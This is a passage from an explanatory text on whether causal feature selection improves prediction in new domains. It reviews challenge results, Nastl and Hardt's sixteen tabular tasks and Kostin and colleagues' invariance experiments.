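| MARTI | 1,024 | 500 | 0.991 (1.000) | 0.921 (0.954) | 0.761 (0.827) |

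Part of the fall in scores was unavoidable, because an effect of the outcome may no longer carry any information about it once manipulated. Even the best reachable score on SIDO fell from 0.947 to 0.767. But causal knowledge would also have helped much more after manipulation. Chang and Lin's scores were at most 0.01 below the best reachable scores on the unmanipulated test sets, 0.03 to 0.05 below on the first manipulated sets and 0.07 to 0.14 below on the second.

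On the second manipulated sets, even the best entry for each dataset fell short of the reachable score by 0.03 to 0.10. Chang and Lin came first on REGED and CINA, second on SIDO and third on MARTI, ahead of some entrants who tried to discover the causal relations. They used one model for all three test sets and ignored the organisers' information about which variables the agent had manipulated in REGED and MARTI. The final ranking averaged scores over the three test sets, and Chang and Lin acknowledge that their strong results without manipulation may have helped them.

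Selecting variables helped even without causal knowledge. On the second manipulated CINA set, Chang and Lin's classifier had an AUC of 0.610 with all 132 variables and 0.816 with the four top-ranked ones, which Chang and Lin suspect are direct causes of the outcome. However, the organisers picked the four-variable model from nine versions by comparing their test scores, whereas cross-validation on the training data had favoured 64 variables. An analyst without labelled cases from the target domain could not have picked it this way.

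Chang and Lin tried four ways of ranking the 143 variables in LUCAP, a practice dataset. All four reached an AUC of 0.970 on the unmanipulated test set, but on the second manipulated set their AUCs ranged from 0.601 to 0.916. The unmanipulated data therefore gave little guidance on which ranking method to choose.

### Causal selection in the challenge

Correct causal knowledge would have raised the scores, but entrants first had to obtain it. Cawley (2008), in *Causal & Non-Causal Feature Selection for Ridge Regression*, tested algorithms that try to infer it from the training data. Cawley used them to select the outcome's estimated Markov blanket, its estimated direct causes, or its estimated direct effects, and compared these selections with a penalized logistic regression that drops variables without regard to causality and with no selection. The final classifier was always ridge regression,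 whose penalty Cawley tuned by holding out one case at a time.

Across all the challenge datasets, causal selection did not significantly improve accuracy over either alternative. Cawley calls this somewhat surprising, but the theory of separating sets makes it less surprising. The Markov blanket and the direct effects are unsafe if the agent manipulates effects of the outcome, and data from an undisturbed system may not reveal the outcome's direct causes.

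None of the three selections takes account of what the agent manipulated, whereas the stable blanket does. The results are therefore evidence against relying only on causes inferred from the training data. They provide little evidence about what an analyst could gain by knowing both the graph and the intervention.

### Sixteen prediction tasks

Many models are used in new domains where no one has intervened on the system. For example, a hospital starts using a model on a different group of patients, or a school district adopts one from elsewhere. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt examined 16 classification tasks of this kind from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Reddy and colleagues try to explain the results of this study with hidden confounders.

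Nastl and Hardt used published research to classify the variables in each task. They call a variable causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. Their larger "arguably causal" set also includes variables that affect the outcome but may also respond to it, and variables that plausibly affect it. They call a variable anti-causal if the outcome almost certainly affects it and it is unlikely to affect the outcome.

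In the diabetes task, for example, the clear causes are sex, education, former smoking and marital status. Obesity is only arguably causal because insulin treatment can lead to weight gain. High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and stroke are anti-causal, since diabetes raises the risk of each. Six of the tasks illustrate how the domains and feature sets differ:

| Task | Training domain | New domain | All variables | Arguably causal | Causal |
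|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | US regions other than New England | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | High school diploma or more | No diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Hypertension | Underweight or normal weight | Overweight or obese | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Poverty | US citizens | Non-citizens | 54 | 43 | 15 |
| Lead in children's blood | Family income above 1.3 times the poverty line | Income at or below that level | 7 | 6 | 5 |
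| Death in hospital | Other insurance or none | Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

The models included boosted trees, several kinds of neural network, methods designed for changing domains and methods based on causal invariance. Nastl and Hardt tried 50 settings of each method and kept the one with the best accuracy on validation data from the training domain. They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison.

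Models that used all the variables had the highest accuracy on all 16 tasks, in both the training domain and the new one, within the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal variables were always at least as accurate as those that used only the clear causes, again within the margin of error. On seven tasks, the models that used only the clear causes predicted the more common class for essentially everyone.

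The size of the advantage varied greatly. In the income task, accuracy in New England ranged from roughly 60% for the weakest predictor to 80% for the best. In the diabetes task, every feature set was about 83% accurate in the new domain, and so was predicting that nobody has diabetes. In the unemployment task, accuracies ranged only from 95% to 96%. When one class is this common, accuracy hardly distinguishes a useful model from a useless one. Nastl and Hardt therefore repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes, and reached the same conclusion.

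Predicting from the causes alone did not make accuracy more stable either, in the sense of a smaller drop in a new domain. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all the variables. It was smaller with the clear causes only for hospital deaths, because that model predicted the majority class for every patient.

### Effects as additional features

Five of the tasks had anti-causal variables, the kind that caused the failure in the mouse example. Used alone, these variables predicted no better than always guessing the majority class in the training domain, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding them to the causes improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

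The combination can work because a variable that is useless alone may become informative alongside others, as allergy did with coughing. The result also means that the information in the effects helped prediction more than any changes in them between these domains hurt it.

Nastl and Hardt also removed the other non-causal variables one at a time. For income, accuracy in the new region fell significantly without marital status, the survey year or insurance through an employer. For voting, it fell without people's opinions on subjects such as abortion and gun control. The state a person lives in helped to predict hypertension, and the hospital helped to predict sepsis. Nastl and Hardt suggest that such variables reflect social and economic circumstances or membership of a group. If so, they are proxies that can remain useful when an unmeasured cause changes.

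They also simulated data in which they could choose which variables shifted. Using all the variables was best except when only the anti-causal variables shifted. Even then, the causes alone did better only if the shift was strong, as in the mouse example.

### Methods that search for invariance

The comparison could be unfair to causal methods if experts had sorted the variables badly. Nastl and Hardt therefore also tested methods that use the data to find a stable predictor. They ran invariant risk minimization and four related methods on the eight tasks that had at least two sizeable training domains, which these methods need. None of the five methods did better on any of these tasks than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal variables.

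Invariant causal prediction was applicable to six tasks. It rejected every feature set in four of them and found no causes in the voting task. It returned variables only for unemployment: a person's relationship to the head of the household and whether the person had worked in the past week. Nastl and Hardt classify the second as a consequence of unemployment.

Those rejections are evidence that the method's assumptions do not hold in these tables, but they don't measure how badly the assumptions fail. The income task had 121,154 validation cases, enough for a test to detect a change too small to matter for prediction. The test can also reject because the model has the wrong functional form. The PC algorithm, a standard method for learning causal graphs, also had trouble. It identified possible causes in only four of 14 tasks, and it proposed high blood pressure as the cause of diabetes.

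Misclassifying one variable would not explain the main result. Removing any single variable from the causal set did not make it better than the full set of variables, except in the ASSISTments task, which involves predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. Nastl and Hardt also drew 500 random subsets of the variables in each of 14 tasks. ASSISTments was again the only task where some subsets did significantly better than the full set in the new domain, and all of those subsets lacked the variable that records which skill the question tests.

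The exception is awkward for both sides, because the skill clearly affects whether a student gets the answer right. Nastl and Hardt don't explain it, but they note that the mix of skills differs greatly between the training schools and the new ones. The model may have had too few training cases for skills that are common in the new schools. A cause can have the same relation to the outcome everywhere and still be a poor feature if the training data don't cover the values common in the new setting.

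### Could these tasks have shown a benefit?

Nastl and Hardt argue that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in tables like these. They add that social scientists would expect this, because even a genuine cause need not have the same effect everywhere. Smaller classes, for example, improved results much less in California than in Tennessee. Nastl and Hardt do not claim to have refuted the theory, but they argue that anyone who recommends causal methods should find real datasets where the methods succeed.

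The way the tasks define their domains makes the central assumption doubtful. The hypertension task trains on people of normal weight or less and tests on heavier people, but being overweight itself raises blood pressure. The unemployment task divides people by education, which affects their chances of finding work, and the lead task divides children by poverty. In each case the domain can affect the outcome in ways that the table does not record. The graph then has an arrow from C1 to Y, and no feature set can separate the two.

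When Y's own mechanism changes, predictions based on its causes are no longer guaranteed to hold, while an effect of Y can reflect the change, as X3 did when the hypothetical drug acted on Y. This may partly explain why anti-causal variables helped in all five tasks that had them. It also means that those tasks do not test the theory's prediction for cases where Y's mechanism stays the same.

Other shifts may leave that mechanism alone but be too mild to change which variables predict best. Suppose that, in the earlier example of an illness, the test's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% in the new domain. The test is not invariant, but it is still more accurate than the exposure, which is right 75% of the time. Models that use every variable will do better on a benchmark made up of such shifts, but their scores cannot be used to predict what will happen when somebody disables or reverses the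 test.

The random subsets provide a rough check for this. If one variable were very misleading in the new domain, subsets without it should often have beaten the full set, as they did for ASSISTments. They did not do so in the other tasks, which suggests that no single variable in those tasks does great harm. The check would miss a slightly harmful variable, because a random subset also leaves out many useful ones. It also tested few of the possible subsets, since the 23 variables in the income task have about 8 million.

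Nastl and Hardt's explanation is that if the domains are positive reweightings of one another, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features (covariate shift), but not in general if they also depend on the outcome. Suppose 40% of patients with certain readings are ill, so the best prediction for them is "healthy". If ill patients are given three times as much weight in the new domain, two thirds of patients with those readings are ill, and the best prediction becomes "ill".

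Under covariate shift, using all the variables is the right choice if the model comes close to the best classifier. Nastl and Hardt think standard methods often come that close on tables with relatively few variables. Their evidence therefore strongly supports using all the variables in new regions or groups that resemble those in the training data, where dropping the non-causal variables would usually have reduced accuracy. The evidence is much weaker for a planned intervention on a known effect of the outcome.

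Kostin and colleagues accept that ordinary models often beat invariant ones on realistic benchmarks, and give two reasons. The source domains usually don't contain enough information to identify the invariant features, and those features may predict weakly even when an analyst finds them. Nastl and Hardt point to problems where causal methods look more promising, including predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital and predicting deaths in hospital after a change in the clinical information system. Both involve a change in how people treat patients or record data, which is closer to an intervention than a move from one region to another.

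### Tests with designed interventions

Experiments with deliberate interventions are a more direct test, but there are fewer of them. The method of Magliacane and colleagues only matched its baseline on the knockout mice. In the light tunnel, Kühne and colleagues found that a stabilized predictor beat a model that used all the variables when the interference was strong.

Kostin and colleagues used the same device for a regression problem, predicting one sensor reading from eight other variables. They hid the remaining variables, including the angles of two polarizing filters, so some of these acted as hidden confounders.

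The source data came from three domains with 10,000 measurements each: one without an intervention and two in which the experimenters had intervened on hidden variables. The target domain had an intervention on something else, which shifted the data strongly. Kostin and colleagues first ran invariant causal prediction on the source domains and kept every feature set that passed its test. They then compared five ways of making predictions, measuring the mean absolute error on 6,000 target cases and averaging over 50 runs:

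| Method | Labelled target cases used | Result in the target domain |
|---|---|---|
| All variables, pooled source data | none | highest error |
| Anchor regression | none | second-highest error |
| Invariant causal prediction | none | third-highest error |
| Candidate with the lowest error on the labelled cases | varying number | less accurate than the new procedure when labels were more plentiful |
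| Kostin and colleagues' procedure | varying number | low error even with few labels |

When Kostin and colleagues tested models under a strong, deliberate intervention, the model with every variable did worst, and a model restricted to the features common to all the invariant sets did better. Anchor regression fell between the two. This order is the reverse of the one Nastl and Hardt found. The researchers had chosen anchor regression's degree of protection against shifts by cross-validation, which cannot show how large the shift in the target domain will be.

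The experiment favours invariance because the target domain had a strong shift. The comparison between the last two rows also comes from the inventors of the winning procedure, but the ordinary source model's poor result does not depend on that procedure.

A second experiment used measurements of gene activity in single human cells, in which researchers had suppressed one gene at a time. Kostin and colleagues took the ten most active genes and picked one at random as the outcome. They excluded cells in which that gene had been suppressed, because there the intervention acted on the outcome itself. The source data combined undisturbed cells with cells from three randomly chosen interventions. For the target domain, they picked the intervention that most changed the genes' variances and correlations.

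Invariant causal prediction accepted no feature set when tested on interventions on single genes, so it could predict only a constant, even though such interventions should suit causal methods well. Kostin and colleagues attribute this to the many genes they did not include, which can act as hidden confounders, and possibly to nonlinear relations. Knowing which gene an experimenter suppressed does not help much if too few genes are measured to block the paths to the outcome.

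Their own procedure could still run, because it can start from all 512 subsets of the nine remaining genes and use labelled target cells to choose among them. They varied the number of labelled cells from 5 to 60 and measured the error on 62 others. If the errors are normally distributed, the mean squared error from one run on 62 cells has a standard error of about 18% of its value, so large differences between methods can be detected more reliably than small ones.

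### Pretrained features and labelled cases

Kostin and colleagues used photographs from inside the light tunnel to test whether pretraining on far more varied data makes a model less likely to depend on accidental features of three source domains. They passed each image through CLIP, a large pretrained image model, and fitted a linear model to predict the lamp's brightness from the 512 numbers CLIP produced. The source domains were the standard setting, one with a different camera aperture and one with a different shutter speed.

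Even with pretrained features, ordinary training, invariant risk minimization and group DRO produced very similar models, all with high errors in the target domain. Kostin and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety among the source domains and the richness of the pretrained features. With so many features available, a model can fit all three source domains well without finding a relation that will hold after the next change.

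The analysts also trained each of the three methods on every non-empty combination of the source domains, which gave 21 candidate models. Choosing the candidate with the lowest error on a few labelled target images led to negative transfer, even though a model trained only on target images was one of the options. The new procedure avoided negative transfer in their test, averaged over five runs. It came close to the best candidate when there were few labels and to the target-only model when there were many.

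Some evidence from medicine suggests that labels from the new domain help. Kostin and colleagues report that a handful of labelled target cases can make causal methods substantially better than models fitted to pooled source data, citing Chen and Bühlmann and a 2025 study in which Londschien and colleagues applied anchor regression to intensive-care data. But the causal methods in that comparison have information about the target domain that the pooled models lack. Isolating the value of causal structure would require giving an ordinary model the same labels.
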